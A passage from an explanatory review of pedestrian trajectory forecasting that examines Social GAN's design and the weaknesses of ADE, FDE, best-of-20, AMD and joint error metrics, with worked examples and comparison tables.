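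The randomness comes in at the start because of how the model is trained. Training works backwards from the error in a predicted path to every weight and adjusts each weight to shrink the error. This calculation could not pass back through positions drawn at random from a bell curve. With the randomness confined to $z$, it can pass back through every later step, because those steps are ordinary arithmetic.

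In the formula, $z$ has no index for the person, which suggests that everyone in a sample shares one draw. This would help coordinate the predicted paths. When two walkers meet head-on, a shared $z$ can make both step to their left in one sample and both to their right in another. With separate draws, they would choose sides independently and step into each other's way in about half of the samples.

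Gupta and colleagues also varied $z$ in a trained model to see what it controls. Moving it in one direction shifted the average path from left to right, and moving it in another changed the predicted walking speed.

### Training against a discriminator

The generator needs a training signal that favours realistic paths without favouring the average one. Gupta and colleagues used the method of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who had applied it to images such as handwritten digits and faces. A second network, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated examples and outputs the probability that each one is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training adjusts the discriminator $D$ to raise the following quantity, and the generator $G$ to lower it:

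$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real examples $x$ in the first term and over random draws $z$ in the second. If the discriminator gives every real path 0.9 and every generated path 0.2, the quantity is $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8 = -0.33$. If it can't tell them apart and gives everything 0.5, the quantity falls to $-\log 4 = -1.39$. Each round of training changes the discriminator's weights a little so that it separates real from generated paths more reliably, then changes the generator's weights a little so that its paths score higher.

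Goodfellow and colleagues worked out where this leads in an ideal case. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator gives an example $x$ the score

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in the data and $p_g(x)$ is how often the generator produces it. For the walker who passes on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the scores are:

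| What the generator produces | Score of a left pass | Score of the middle path | Score of a right pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle path | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always a left pass | 1/3 | does not occur | 1 |
| Left and right equally often | 1/2 | does not occur | 1/2 |

The middle path scores zero, so training moves the generator away from it. If every generated path passes on the left, a path on the right would score higher, so training pushes the generator to produce some. Changing the mix stops raising the score only when the proportions match those in the recordings. An ideal generator would therefore also produce intrusions into groups as often as they occur in the recordings.

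The proof of this guarantee assumes that training can change the probabilities directly. In practice, training changes the weights of a network, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) concludes that the guarantee then does not apply. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that a generator can collapse, producing the same output for many different values of $z$. A collapsed pedestrian model might predict in every sample that everyone passes on the left.

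Forecasting adds a difficulty because each past in a recording has only one future. The discriminator never receives both a left pass and a right pass that follow exactly the same 3.2 s of observed motion, so it can penalise missing variety only to the extent that similar situations in the data turned out differently.

Social GAN's discriminator has its own encoder, which takes a person's 8 observed positions followed by either the 12 actual positions or 12 predicted ones. A small network turns the encoder's final hidden state into a score. Gupta and colleagues hoped that the discriminator would learn "subtle social interaction rules" and reject paths that break them. It can learn to reject a path with an impossibly sharp turn or a sudden jump in speed. But as the paper describes it, the discriminator's input is one person's path without anyone else's, so it can't detect a collision. Later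 adversarial models, such as the one in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*, set out to make forecasts safer.

### The variety loss

Adversarial training was not enough to produce different futures. Gupta and colleagues combined it with a penalty on the distance between the predicted path and the actual one, and found that the samples still resembled the average path and hardly changed when $z$ did.

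The distance penalty is a likely cause of this loss of variety, since it pulls every sample towards the single recorded path. *Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories* (2020) describes the resulting predictions as averages fitted to all the likely futures at once. Amirian, Hayet and Pettré (2019) observed the same loss of variety in *Social Ways* and left the distance penalty out of their adversarial model.

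Gupta and colleagues kept the penalty but applied it only to the closest of $k$ samples. They called this the variety loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{variety}} = \min_k \left\lVert Y_i - \hat{Y}_i^{(k)} \right\rVert$$

$Y_i$ is the person's actual path and $\hat{Y}_i^{(k)}$ is the path in sample $k$. Suppose the model draws two samples for the walker who may pass 0.5 m to the left or to the right. If both samples take the middle path, the closest one is off by 0.5 m whichever way he goes. If one sample goes left and the other goes right, the closest one is correct either way. Spreading the samples out therefore lowers the loss. With 20 samples, the 19 that aren't closest receive no distance penalty, and only the discriminator keeps them realistic.

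The formula picks the best path for one person, $i$, but the paper's text describes picking the best prediction for each scene, and this ambiguity matters for groups. Choosing once per scene means that training improves both members of a couple within the same sample, whereas choosing for each person can take one friend's best path from a sample in which the pair turns left and the other's from a sample in which they turn right. Weng and colleagues argue that training each person's path separately in this way may fail to keep together people who are walking side by side. They also show that AgentFormer, a later model without a discriminator, still uses a loss of this kind, with a term that trains the closest sample separately for each person.

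The variety loss also distorts how often each outcome appears. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) show that when the number of samples is large, the best solution is approximately the square root of the true probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. They write out the proof for one dimension. Rare outcomes therefore appear too often in the model's samples.

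Suppose three quarters of walkers go around a certain kind of pair and one quarter go through it, and each outcome covers an equally wide range of positions. The square roots of 0.75 and 0.25 are 0.87 and 0.50, which become 63% and 37% when rescaled to add up to 100%. About 7 of the model's 20 samples would then show a walker going through the pair, instead of the correct 5.

Thiede and Brahma tested this on the released version of Social GAN, using the Zara1 recordings. When they sharpened the predicted distribution to undo the effect, the actual positions became more probable at the first two predicted steps, as the theory suggests. From the third step on, sharpening made the forecasts worse. They think too many of Social GAN's samples had by then drifted to places where people rarely go. The square-root rule therefore doesn't fully describe Social GAN, which is also trained adversarially.

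Amirian and colleagues doubted that the variety loss preserves variety. They found few situations in the standard recordings with clearly separate outcomes, so they made an artificial test with six starting paths that each split into three branches. They trained the same network in several ways. Plain adversarial training lost some of the branches, and so did versions that added a squared-distance penalty or the variety loss over 20 samples. They found no evidence that the variety loss did better than plain adversarial training. Two other forms of adversarial training kept almost all the branches. The test used their network instead of Gupta's and involved no interaction between people, so it is evidence about the loss more than about Social GAN as a whole.

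### Accuracy with and without pooling

Gupta and colleagues compared several versions of their model with simpler ones. These are the errors for 12 predicted steps, averaged over the five ETH and UCY sets:

| Model | Samples | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line fit | 1 | 0.79 m | 1.59 m |
| Plain LSTM | 1 | 0.70 m | 1.52 m |
| Social LSTM, as run by Gupta and colleagues | 1 | 0.72 m | 1.54 m |
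| Social GAN without variety loss or pooling | 1 | 0.74 m | 1.54 m |
| Social GAN without variety loss or pooling | best of 20 | 0.67 m | 1.41 m |
| Social GAN with variety loss, without pooling | best of 20 | 0.58 m | 1.18 m |
| Social GAN with variety loss and pooling | best of 20 | 0.61 m | 1.21 m |

With a single sample, Social GAN had an ADE of 0.74 m, worse than a plain LSTM's 0.70 m. Gupta and colleagues explain that one sample shows one plausible future, which need not be the one that happened. That is reasonable, but it makes the comparison between Social GAN's best average of 0.58 m and the LSTM's 0.70 m uneven, because Social GAN had 20 tries and the LSTM had one. Drawing 20 samples reduced Social GAN's error by 0.07 m, and the variety loss reduced it by another 0.09 m. Even with 20 tries, Social GAN was less accurate than a straight line on the Hotel set, where its best version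 had an ADE of 0.67 m and the line had 0.39 m.

Pooling, the only part of the generator that carries information about other people, made the average ADE slightly worse. Nearly all of the difference comes from Univ, the most crowded of the five sets, where the ADE was 0.60 m without pooling and 0.76 m with it. Over the other four sets, the ADE averaged 0.57 m without pooling and 0.58 m with it.

This is unexpected, since information about other people should help most in a crowded scene. Gupta and colleagues give one figure per set and don't report how much it varies between training runs, so small differences mean little. The gap on Univ is less likely to come from that variation alone. Amirian and colleagues list lower errors for Social GAN, but in their figures the version with pooling is also worse on average (0.53 m against 0.47 m), and the gap is again largest on Univ. One possible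 reason is that a model tested on Univ has trained only on less crowded scenes, so the maximum over many neighbours may take values that were rare in training.

### The group demonstrations

Gupta and colleagues argued that pooling makes the forecasts coherent and in line with social norms, a benefit that the scores don't measure. They supported this with two sets of pictures.

The first set of pictures uses four constructed scenes: two people meeting, one person meeting a group, a faster person coming up behind a slower one, and two people meeting at an angle. The models were trained on real recordings, and the versions with and without pooling each generated 300 samples per scene. Each picture shows where the samples are densest and their average path.

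When two people meet, the version with pooling predicts that they give way to the right, while the version without it predicts a collision. The version with pooling also predicts that a faster person overtakes on the right, and that when two people meet at an angle, one slows down for the other. In the group scene, Gupta and colleagues report that only the version with pooling predicts avoidance while the couple stays together.

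The second set shows real situations from the recordings, with four samples for each. In one, two couples walk towards each other. In some samples, one couple or the other changes direction, and the couples give way to the left. Gupta and colleagues point out that the convention might be to give way to the right, but that doing so here would cause a collision. They conclude that their model recognises that people are moving in groups.

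The pictures show that pooling affects the forecasts, and in these scenes the effect looks sensible. But the version without pooling is easy to outperform, because it has no information about other people and could avoid them only by luck. A comparison with the social force model, which also responds to other people, would have been more informative.

It is hard to tell from a picture of 300 overlaid samples whether the couple stays together. Suppose two friends walk 0.7 m apart, and each moves 0.5 m left in half of the samples and 0.5 m right in the other half. If they always move together, they stay 0.7 m apart. If they move independently, they end up 1.7 m apart in a quarter of the samples, far enough for someone to walk between them, and cross over in another quarter. The density and the average path are the same in both cases.

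The pictures of the real scenes avoid this problem because each shows a single sample. However, Gupta and colleagues chose the samples to illustrate different behaviours. One is the closest to what happened, and others show people changing speed or direction. Four chosen samples can't show how often the couples give way to the left, or how often somebody walks between two partners. The left turn suggests that the model had not learned to turn right every time, although a model whose samples vary at random would also sometimes turn left.

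It is also unclear whether the model's predicted walkers avoid groups or just individuals. A walker who keeps clear of each member of a couple separately will usually go around both. Two people who have been walking in parallel at the same speed will stay together in the forecast if the model merely continues their movement. A test to separate these explanations would have to change whether the two people appear to be a group while keeping their positions the same, for example by comparing two people who have walked together for the whole 3.2 s with two who have only just drawn level.

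The abstract says Social GAN outperforms earlier work at collision avoidance, among other things, but the paper's two tables cover only displacement error and computing speed. Gupta and colleagues had 300 samples of a person meeting a group, for both versions, and could have counted how often the person walked through the group and how often the couple separated. The number of intrusions would still mean little without the rate in similar real encounters. The published evidence doesn't show whether the version with pooling is better in the rare moments when people must avoid each other and worse the rest of the time, or whether the chosen scenes are just favourable ones.

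Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real pedestrians act on what they can see, while the pooling step receives the position of everyone in the scene, including people behind the walker. In one of their examples from real data, a person is walking faster than someone ahead. In one predicted sample, the slower person steps aside while the faster one continues straight on. This can happen if the slower person hears footsteps or glances back, but usually the person behind has to avoid the one in front.

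In Helbing and Molnár's 1995 simulations, anything outside a walker's 200° field of view had half the usual effect on the walker. Social GAN would have to learn such a rule from the recordings, and its design makes that difficult. The network that processes each neighbour receives the neighbour's relative position and past movement but not the walker's heading, so at that stage it cannot distinguish a person in front of the walker from one behind.

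## What ADE and FDE do not show

Gupta and colleagues argued that pooling improves Social GAN's forecasts in ways that ADE and FDE don't measure. Their evidence was weak, but such improvements are possible because both scores measure only how far a forecast is from one recorded path. Two forecasts can have the same error when only one shows somebody walking into a group. A model can even lower its error by making its forecasts less realistic.

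### Errors in different directions

Two friends are walking side by side, each 0.4 m from the line midway between them. A man coming the other way passes 1.2 m from that line, and so 0.8 m from the nearer friend. One model predicts he will pass 1.7 m from the line, and another predicts 0.7 m. If each forecast is off by the same amount at every step, both have an ADE and an FDE of 0.5 m. But the first forecast puts him 1.3 m from the nearer friend, and the second puts him 0.3 m away. These distances are between the centres of people's bodies, which are about 0.45 m wide, so in the second forecast he walks into the nearer friend.

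Averaging over time can hide a collision almost completely. Suppose a model predicts the man's path exactly, except at the three steps around the moment he passes the friends, where it puts him 0.3 m, 0.6 m and 0.3 m too close to them. At the middle step he is 0.2 m from the nearer friend, which is again a collision. The prediction's ADE is only 1.2 / 12 = 0.1 m, about half the average error of the most accurate current models, and its FDE is zero.

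*Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) argues that a score should separate harmless errors from catastrophic ones and give the catastrophic ones more weight, without depending on any particular planner. This is hard because the same error can be harmless for one plan and dangerous for another. For example, given the seemingly safe forecast of 1.7 m, a robot driving between the man and the friends would plan for a gap of 1.3 m when the actual gap is 0.8 m.

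A simpler remedy is to count large errors. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (2026) reports how often ADE and FDE exceed a threshold, and how large the errors are in those cases. This reveals rare failures that an average would hide. It doesn't distinguish errors by direction, because both forecasts of the man are off by 0.5 m and so fall on the same side of any threshold.

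### Best paths from different samples

The best-of-K score has a further problem with groups, because it uses the closest path for each person separately. Suppose two friends, A and B, turn left together at a corner, and a model produces two samples:

| | A | B | Together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | left | left | yes |
| Sample 1 | left | right | no |
| Sample 2 | right | left | no |
| Paths that count | left, from sample 1 | left, from sample 2 | yes |

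If the left turns are exact, the best-of-2 ADE is zero, even though both samples split the pair. A second model might predict in both samples that the friends turn left together, but 0.2 m too wide. Its ADE would be 0.2 m, so it would rank lower, even though only this model correctly predicted that the friends would stay together.

With 20 samples and ten people, there are $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, ways to pick one path per person, and the model predicted only 20 of these combinations. Finet and colleagues point out that the combination with the lowest error may not occur in any sample. Joint scores such as JADE avoid this by choosing one sample for the whole scene. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same distinction for road traffic.

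Social GAN's shared random draw should help keep its samples coherent, but the best-of-20 score doesn't measure this benefit. If we shuffled each person's 20 paths separately, so that every sample became a random mixture, the score would stay the same.

A robot can manage with separate forecasts for each person if its planner keeps clear of every place where someone might be. Finet and colleagues accept that robot navigation may prioritize accuracy for each person, combined with safety checks. But to decide whether a gap will open between two people, the robot needs to know where both will be in the same future.

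### Guessing in every direction

A model can lower its best-of-20 error by spreading its guesses widely, because only the closest path counts. Kothari and Alahi demonstrate this in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* with a hand-designed predictor. It produces 20 straight paths from a person's last observed velocity by combining five directions (straight ahead, and 25° and 50° to either side) with four speeds (25%, 75%, 100% and 125% of the current speed). The predictor uses no training data and ignores everyone else in the scene.

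The fan leaves few large gaps. Someone who keeps walking at 1.2 m/s covers about 5.8 m in 4.8 s. At that speed, neighbouring paths end 2.5 m apart, so anyone who sets off within 50° of straight ahead finishes within 1.25 m of the end of one of them. Most people hardly turn, so they finish much closer than that to the end of the middle path.

Kothari and Alahi compared the fan with three learned models. STGAT and Social-STGCNN represent the people in a scene as a graph in order to capture their interactions, while the third, a transformer, ignores interactions. These are averages of the results for the five ETH and UCY sets:

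| Predictor | Best-of-20 ADE | Best-of-20 FDE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made fan | 0.32 m | 0.58 m | 7.3% |
| STGAT | 0.38 m | 0.74 m | 6.1% |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.42 m | 0.72 m | 14.7% |
| Transformer | 0.44 m | 0.68 m | 8.7% |

The published errors are rounded to 0.1 m, so small differences between them mean little. But a rule only a few lines long did at least as well as three trained networks.

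Kothari and Alahi argue that the collision rate, the share of people whose predicted path hits someone else's, shows that the fan is a poor predictor. Their figures only partly support this. The fan had a higher collision rate than STGAT in all five scenes, but a lower rate than Social-STGCNN in all of them, including 15.7% against 25.0% in Univ. It also had a lower rate than the transformer in four of the five. A predictor that takes no account of other people can therefore have fewer collisions than one designed to model how they interact.

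The SGANv2 paper recommends scoring the best of three samples instead of the best of 20. The fan's ADE then averages 0.62 m, compared with 0.60 m for both STGAT and Social-STGCNN and 0.54 m for SGANv2. The fan loses its lead but stays within 0.02 m of the two graph models.

Spreading out forecasts also lowers the error of models that do learn. Thiede and Brahma showed that the variety loss favours forecasts that are too spread out, and the best-of-K score is the same quantity used for testing instead of training. In one check, they drew 50,000 outcomes from a bell curve and measured how close the nearest of 256 samples came to each. The average error was lowest when the samples came from a curve about 1.4 times as wide as the true one. They argue that the bias grows with the number of samples. They therefore see a problem in using this score to compare a model trained with the variety loss,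 such as Social GAN, with models trained without it.

Finet and colleagues suggest plotting the error against $K$ instead of reporting it only at $K = 20$. Two models with the same best-of-20 error may differ widely at $K = 5$. Finet and colleagues think 5 is closer to the number of futures a planner has time to evaluate.

### The other 19 samples

In the earlier example, a quarter of walkers go through a certain kind of pair, so a correct set of 20 samples has 15 walkers going around and 5 going through. If everyone who goes around follows one path and everyone who goes through follows another, the best-of-20 ADE is zero for this set, but also for a set with 19 going around and one going through, or the reverse. The score therefore can't show whether a model predicts intrusions about as often as they happen.

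*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) instead averages the error over all 20 samples, because in real use nobody can know in advance which will be closest. But the average has the opposite bias. If the paths around the pair and through it are 1 m apart, the correct mixture of 15 samples around and 5 through has an expected error of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 m, while a model that never predicts an intrusion has an expected error of only 0.25 m.

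Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Implicit*, proposed two scores that take account of the whole set of samples. The first, the average Mahalanobis distance (AMD), measures how far the actual position is from the centre of the predicted ones, in units of their spread. For one person at one step, with actual position $\mathbf{y}$, mean predicted position $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ (which describes how widely the samples spread in each direction), the distance is

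$$M = \sqrt{(\mathbf{y} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\, (\mathbf{y} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

AMD is the average of $M$ over all people and steps. If the samples are centred 0.5 m from the actual position and have a standard deviation of 0.5 m in every direction, $M$ is 1. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 m, $M$ is 5, because the model predicted a small area and the person was well outside it.

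A model could get a very low AMD by scattering its samples over the whole street. To prevent this, the second score, the average maximum eigenvalue (AMV), measures the variance of the samples in the direction in which they spread the most. It is 0.25 m² and 0.01 m² in the two cases above. A good model should have both a low AMD and a low AMV.

To compare these scores with the usual ones, Mohamed and colleagues shifted all the samples from several trained models by 1 cm and by 10 cm. The best-of-20 errors changed very little or not at all, presumably because a different sample became the closest. AMD changed, but AMV did not, because moving all the samples together doesn't alter their spread.

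The new scores also separated models that the old ones had placed close together. These are averages for ETH and UCY:

| Model | ADE | FDE | AMD | AMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 0.58 m | 1.18 m | 2.47 | 0.361 m² |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.44 m | 0.75 m | 2.39 | 0.104 m² |
| Trajectron++ | 0.19 m | 0.41 m | 1.84 | 0.183 m² |
| ExpertTraj | 0.17 m | 0.35 m | 38.4 | 0.004 m² |
| Social-Implicit | 0.33 m | 0.67 m | 1.63 | 0.174 m² |

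ExpertTraj has the lowest ADE by 2 cm but by far the highest AMD. Its samples lie so close together that the actual position usually falls far outside their spread. Its AMD and AMV are available for only three of the five sets, but the difference from Trajectron++ is large in all three.

AMD also has faults. It rises without limit as the samples move closer together, so a model that makes a single accurate forecast can't be scored unless researchers train it several times to get a spread. Mohamed and colleagues consider how to compare such models with those that produce many samples an open question. They also rank models by the average of AMD and AMV, although AMD is a number of standard deviations and AMV is an area in square metres. Their own model, Social-Implicit, ranks first, but its ADE is much higher than that of Trajectron++.

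A more serious fault appears when there are two likely outcomes. If the samples form several clusters, Mohamed and colleagues fit a bell curve to each one. They measure the distance from the overall mean, but in units based on the width of the individual clusters. For the walker who is equally likely to pass an oncoming person 0.5 m to the left or to the right, a correct forecast has two tight clusters, each with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1 m. The overall mean is in the middle, 0.5 m from where the walker will be, so the distance is 5. A single cluster around the middle path with a standard deviation of 0.5 m has a distance of only 1 and nearly the same AMV (0.25 m², against 0.26 m² for the correct forecast), so it scores better even though it is centred on the oncoming person.

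Thiede and Brahma instead recommend supplementing the best-of-K score with the probability the model assigned to the person's actual position at each step. If a model produces only samples, researchers have to estimate this probability, usually by placing a small bell curve on every sample and adding the curves up. Mohamed and colleagues found that the result depends on the shape of the curve. Trajectron++ scored better than Social-Implicit with bell curves, but worse on AMD. All of these measures score each person separately, so none of them would detect the two samples that split up A and B.

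### Easy walks and the constant-velocity rule

Even a perfect distance score would show little about groups if it averaged over thousands of people who walk straight ahead. A very simple predictor does surprisingly well on such people by repeating the movement between their last two observed positions 12 times.

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared this constant-velocity rule with neural networks on the ETH and UCY sets. The rule had the lowest average error among models that make a single forecast. To compare it with Social GAN, they made 20 forecasts by turning the person's direction by random angles with a standard deviation of 25°. The best of the 20 had an average ADE of 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for the released version of Social GAN.

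Social GAN was more accurate in three of the five sets (Univ, Zara1 and Zara2), so the rule's lead in this average comes from the other two, above all Hotel. Schöller and colleagues explain that learned models do badly on Hotel because most people there walk vertically in the set's coordinates, while most people in the other sets walk horizontally. A network trained on the other sets therefore learns a directional bias that is wrong for Hotel. When they gave a simple network relative movements instead of positions and rotated the training paths at random, its ADE on Hotel fell from 1.59 m to 0.30 m.

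Two later comparisons give a clearer view of how the rule has held up. Eiffert, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Crowd GAN*, tested it against several networks, including one that they had designed themselves. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *TrajEvo*, used a language model to write and improve short prediction programs, and compared these with both simple rules and recent networks. The table shows average ADE and FDE in metres:

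| Comparison | Constant velocity, one path | Constant velocity, best of 20 | Social GAN | Most accurate other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schöller and colleagues | 0.39 / 0.83 | 0.28 / 0.56 | 0.32 / 0.60 | 0.44 / 0.91 (RED) |
| Eiffert and colleagues | 0.48 / 0.98 | – | 0.69 / 1.54 | 0.47 / 1.00 (SR-LSTM) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.52 / 1.15 | 0.47 / 1.02 | 0.61 / 1.21 | 0.20 / 0.32 (MoFlow) |

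In 2020 the straight-line rule was still about as accurate as the best network in the comparison, and it beat Social GAN in all five sets of recordings. By 2025 the best networks had less than half the rule's error on these recordings, even when the rule had 20 tries.

The advantage shrank when Zhao and colleagues tested predictors developed on ETH and UCY in an unfamiliar place, using drone recordings of the Stanford campus, where errors are in pixels. Their evolved programs had an average ADE of 12.6, compared with 14.6 for EigenTrajectory, one of the most accurate networks on ETH and UCY, and 18.8 for a single constant-velocity path. In one of the five versions of the test, constant velocity with random directions had a lower ADE than MoFlow (16.3 against 17.3) but a higher FDE.

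These programs also show how much of the test consists of straight walks. During the search, the language model received a tally of how often each of the 20 samples came closest to the person's actual path. In the tally Zhao and colleagues print, a straight continuation was closest in 67 cases, and the next best sample in 10. The program for Zara1 uses ten of its samples for nearly straight paths, five for curves, three for avoiding collisions and two for slowing down.

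Schöller and colleagues also tested whether information about other people lowers the error. They trained two networks in three ways: with no information about neighbours, with the past positions of the 12 nearest neighbours, and with the actual future positions of those neighbours. The ADE of the simpler network was 0.42 m, 0.47 m and 0.44 m, respectively. Even the actual future positions did not improve the forecasts. This agrees with the slightly higher error of Social GAN with pooling.

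Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions are either too complex to predict or too small to matter on average. Their experiment can't show which. It also supplied neighbours' positions in only one simple way, as a list sorted by distance, and a better design might have made use of them. If the second explanation holds for groups, it describes the average score, not how much groups affect the people who meet them. If 5% of the people in a test set have to steer around a group, and a new model improves the forecast for each of them by 50 cm, the average ADE falls by only 2.5 cm. Mohamed and colleagues note that successive leading models differ by about 1 cm in ADE, which could be an error in the marked positions. A real advance in predicting group avoidance would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between models.

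Reporting difficult cases separately helps with this. *SAIL* (2026), a predictor for self-driving cars, reports its errors on the hardest 1% to 5% of cases in ETH and UCY separately. But it defines hard cases by the size of the error, so they can include a lone pedestrian who suddenly turns back. To find out how a model handles groups, researchers have to select the encounters with groups.

### The case for ADE and FDE

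Both scores are easy to compute because they need only the recorded positions, without labels for groups or a choice of how close is too close. They are easy to understand because they are in metres. They also rule out bad models, since a forecast that is 3 m off is of no use to a robot even if the predicted people behave politely.

Current errors are too large to guarantee that a sample gets movement around groups right. If every position in a sample were within 0.1 m of the actual one, the distance between any two people would be within 0.2 m of the actual distance, so pairs would stay together and walkers would go around or through them as they really did. But current best-of-20 errors average about 0.2 m per person, which allows the distance between two people to be wrong by 0.4 m, about half the distance between the man and the nearer friend in the first example. The small errors would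 also have to be in the same sample, which the best-of-K score doesn't measure.

Choosing the best of several samples also makes sense because it doesn't penalise a plausible future that didn't occur. Kothari and Alahi handle such futures differently, by measuring how far the predicted end point is from the person's final goal and by counting collisions. They could do this in simulated scenes, where every person's goal is known.

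ADE and FDE scores from different papers are less comparable than they seem, although comparison with earlier work is the most common argument for using them. The constant-velocity rule has no training and no randomness, so it should have the same error in every paper that uses the same data. Yet its average ADE is 0.39 m in Schöller et al., 0.48 m in Eiffert et al., 0.52 m in Zhao et al. and about 0.56 m in Kothari and Alahi. One likely reason is that Schöller et al. included people who leave the picture after only two predicted steps, when errors are still small. The spread of 0.17 m is many times larger than the differences between recent models.

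Some papers, such as *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also square the distances. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* lists its results for a single forecast next to Social GAN's results for the best of 20 forecasts, which puts the newer model at a disadvantage.

### What researchers report now

Most of these objections date from before 2023, yet the best-of-20 scores remain the standard. Finet and colleagues call them "the dominant evaluation tools" and consider them useful but insufficient. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of methods based on language models and similar systems, lists them as the primary measures for pedestrians, typically with 20 samples.

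Individual papers follow the same practice. *ViTE* (2025) uses ADE and FDE, as does *Encore* (2026) for its results on ETH and UCY. *Diffusion^2* (2025), which predicts from very short observations, reports the lowest error among 20 predicted futures "to ensure a fair comparison". *Socialality Anchors* (2026), which builds its predictions around groups, also compares itself with other models by best-of-20 ADE and FDE.

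Some researchers use the scores while acknowledging their faults. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) concedes that the best-of-K score favours models with varied outputs. It keeps the score to compare its results with those of Social LSTM, Social GAN and Social-STGCNN, and leaves measures of probability to future work. Finet and colleagues say such habits persist because of academic inertia. They argue that a somewhat inaccurate forecast that keeps a group together may be preferable to a more accurate one that splits it, a preference that ADE and FDE cannot reflect.

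## Scoring people together: joint error, collisions and group measures

To favour a forecast that keeps a group together, a score has to judge everyone in the same sample at once.

### JADE and JFDE

The joint errors JADE and JFDE use the same distances as ADE and FDE but in a different order. Best-of-K ADE picks the closest path for each person and then averages over people. JADE averages over everyone in a sample first and then picks the sample with the lowest average:

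$$\text{JADE}_K = \min_{k=1,\dots,K} \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_i^{t,k} - \mathbf{y}_i^t \right\rVert$$

$$\text{JFDE}_K = \min_{k=1,\dots,K} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_i^{T,k} - \mathbf{y}_i^T \right\rVert$$

The model that split up two friends who turned left together predicted only A turning left in one sample and only B in the other. If the friend who goes the wrong way is off by 2 m on average, each sample has a mean error of (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 m. The model's JADE is therefore 1 m, whereas its best-of-2 ADE was zero. The rival model kept the friends together but predicted a turn 0.2 m too wide. Its JADE and ADE are both 0.2 m, so JADE correctly ranks it first.

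Road traffic researchers, who call these scores scene-level errors, used them before Weng and colleagues applied them to pedestrians. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* calls them minSADE and minSFDE.

In crowded scenes, JADE unfairly penalises a model when people move independently. Suppose ten strangers are far apart and each is equally likely to turn left or right. A model with exactly the right probabilities will almost always have a correct path for each person among its 20 samples, so its ADE is close to zero. But each sample has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten people right, and the best of 20 typically gets about eight right. If a wrong turn adds 2 m of error, JADE is about 0.4 m, even though the model has made no mistake about how people affect each other.

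A simple check can separate this effect from real coordination, though it is a suggestion, not an established test. The check is to shuffle each person's 20 paths, so that every sample becomes a random mixture, and calculate JADE again. ADE stays the same. If JADE rises, the original samples were coordinated, and if it doesn't, the model might as well have predicted everyone separately.

JADE also measures how accurate the predicted positions are, not whether people stay together. Suppose two friends walk side by side, 0.8 m apart. One forecast places both of them 0.4 m too far left, so they stay 0.8 m apart. Another places each of them 0.4 m too far outward, so they end up 1.6 m apart. JADE is 0.4 m for both forecasts. *Coherent Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting in Team Sports with CausalTraj* (2025) also notes that a low joint error implies coherent positions, but the score doesn't test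 coherence directly.

Joint and separate errors can move in opposite directions. *SRA* (2026) describes an add-on for existing predictors and tests it on basketball, soccer and football players. The add-on lowered JADE and JFDE in every combination of model and sport except one, where ADE and FDE improved but both joint errors got worse, consistently over three evaluation runs.

### Seven predictors scored again

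Weng and colleagues calculated joint errors for seven published predictors on ETH and UCY, using existing trained models where they could and retraining the others. They gave the predictors no maps or images, which put Y-Net at a disadvantage because it was designed to use a map. They also corrected an error in the Trajectron++ code that had given it access to data it should not have had. They report an ADE of 0.316 m for Trajectron++, compared with the 0.19 m that Mohamed and colleagues list.

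The table shows averages over the five sets for 20 samples. A collision means that the centres of two predicted people come within 0.2 m of each other. The two "joint" models are versions that Weng and colleagues trained in a new way.

| Predictor | ADE | JADE | JFDE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 0.528 m | 0.589 m | 1.212 m | 7.1% |
| Trajectron++ | 0.316 m | 0.445 m | 0.874 m | 11.3% |
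| PECNet | 0.302 m | 0.471 m | 0.967 m | 9.2% |
| Y-Net | 0.257 m | 0.475 m | 0.974 m | 11.1% |
| MemoNet | 0.219 m | 0.428 m | 0.866 m | 9.2% |
| View Vertically | 0.267 m | 0.408 m | 0.734 m | 7.7% |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 m | 0.384 m | 0.749 m | 6.3% |
| Joint View Vertically | 0.292 m | 0.392 m | 0.684 m | 8.8% |
| Joint AgentFormer | 0.245 m | 0.357 m | 0.672 m | 5.4% |
| Recorded paths | – | – | – | 0.5% |

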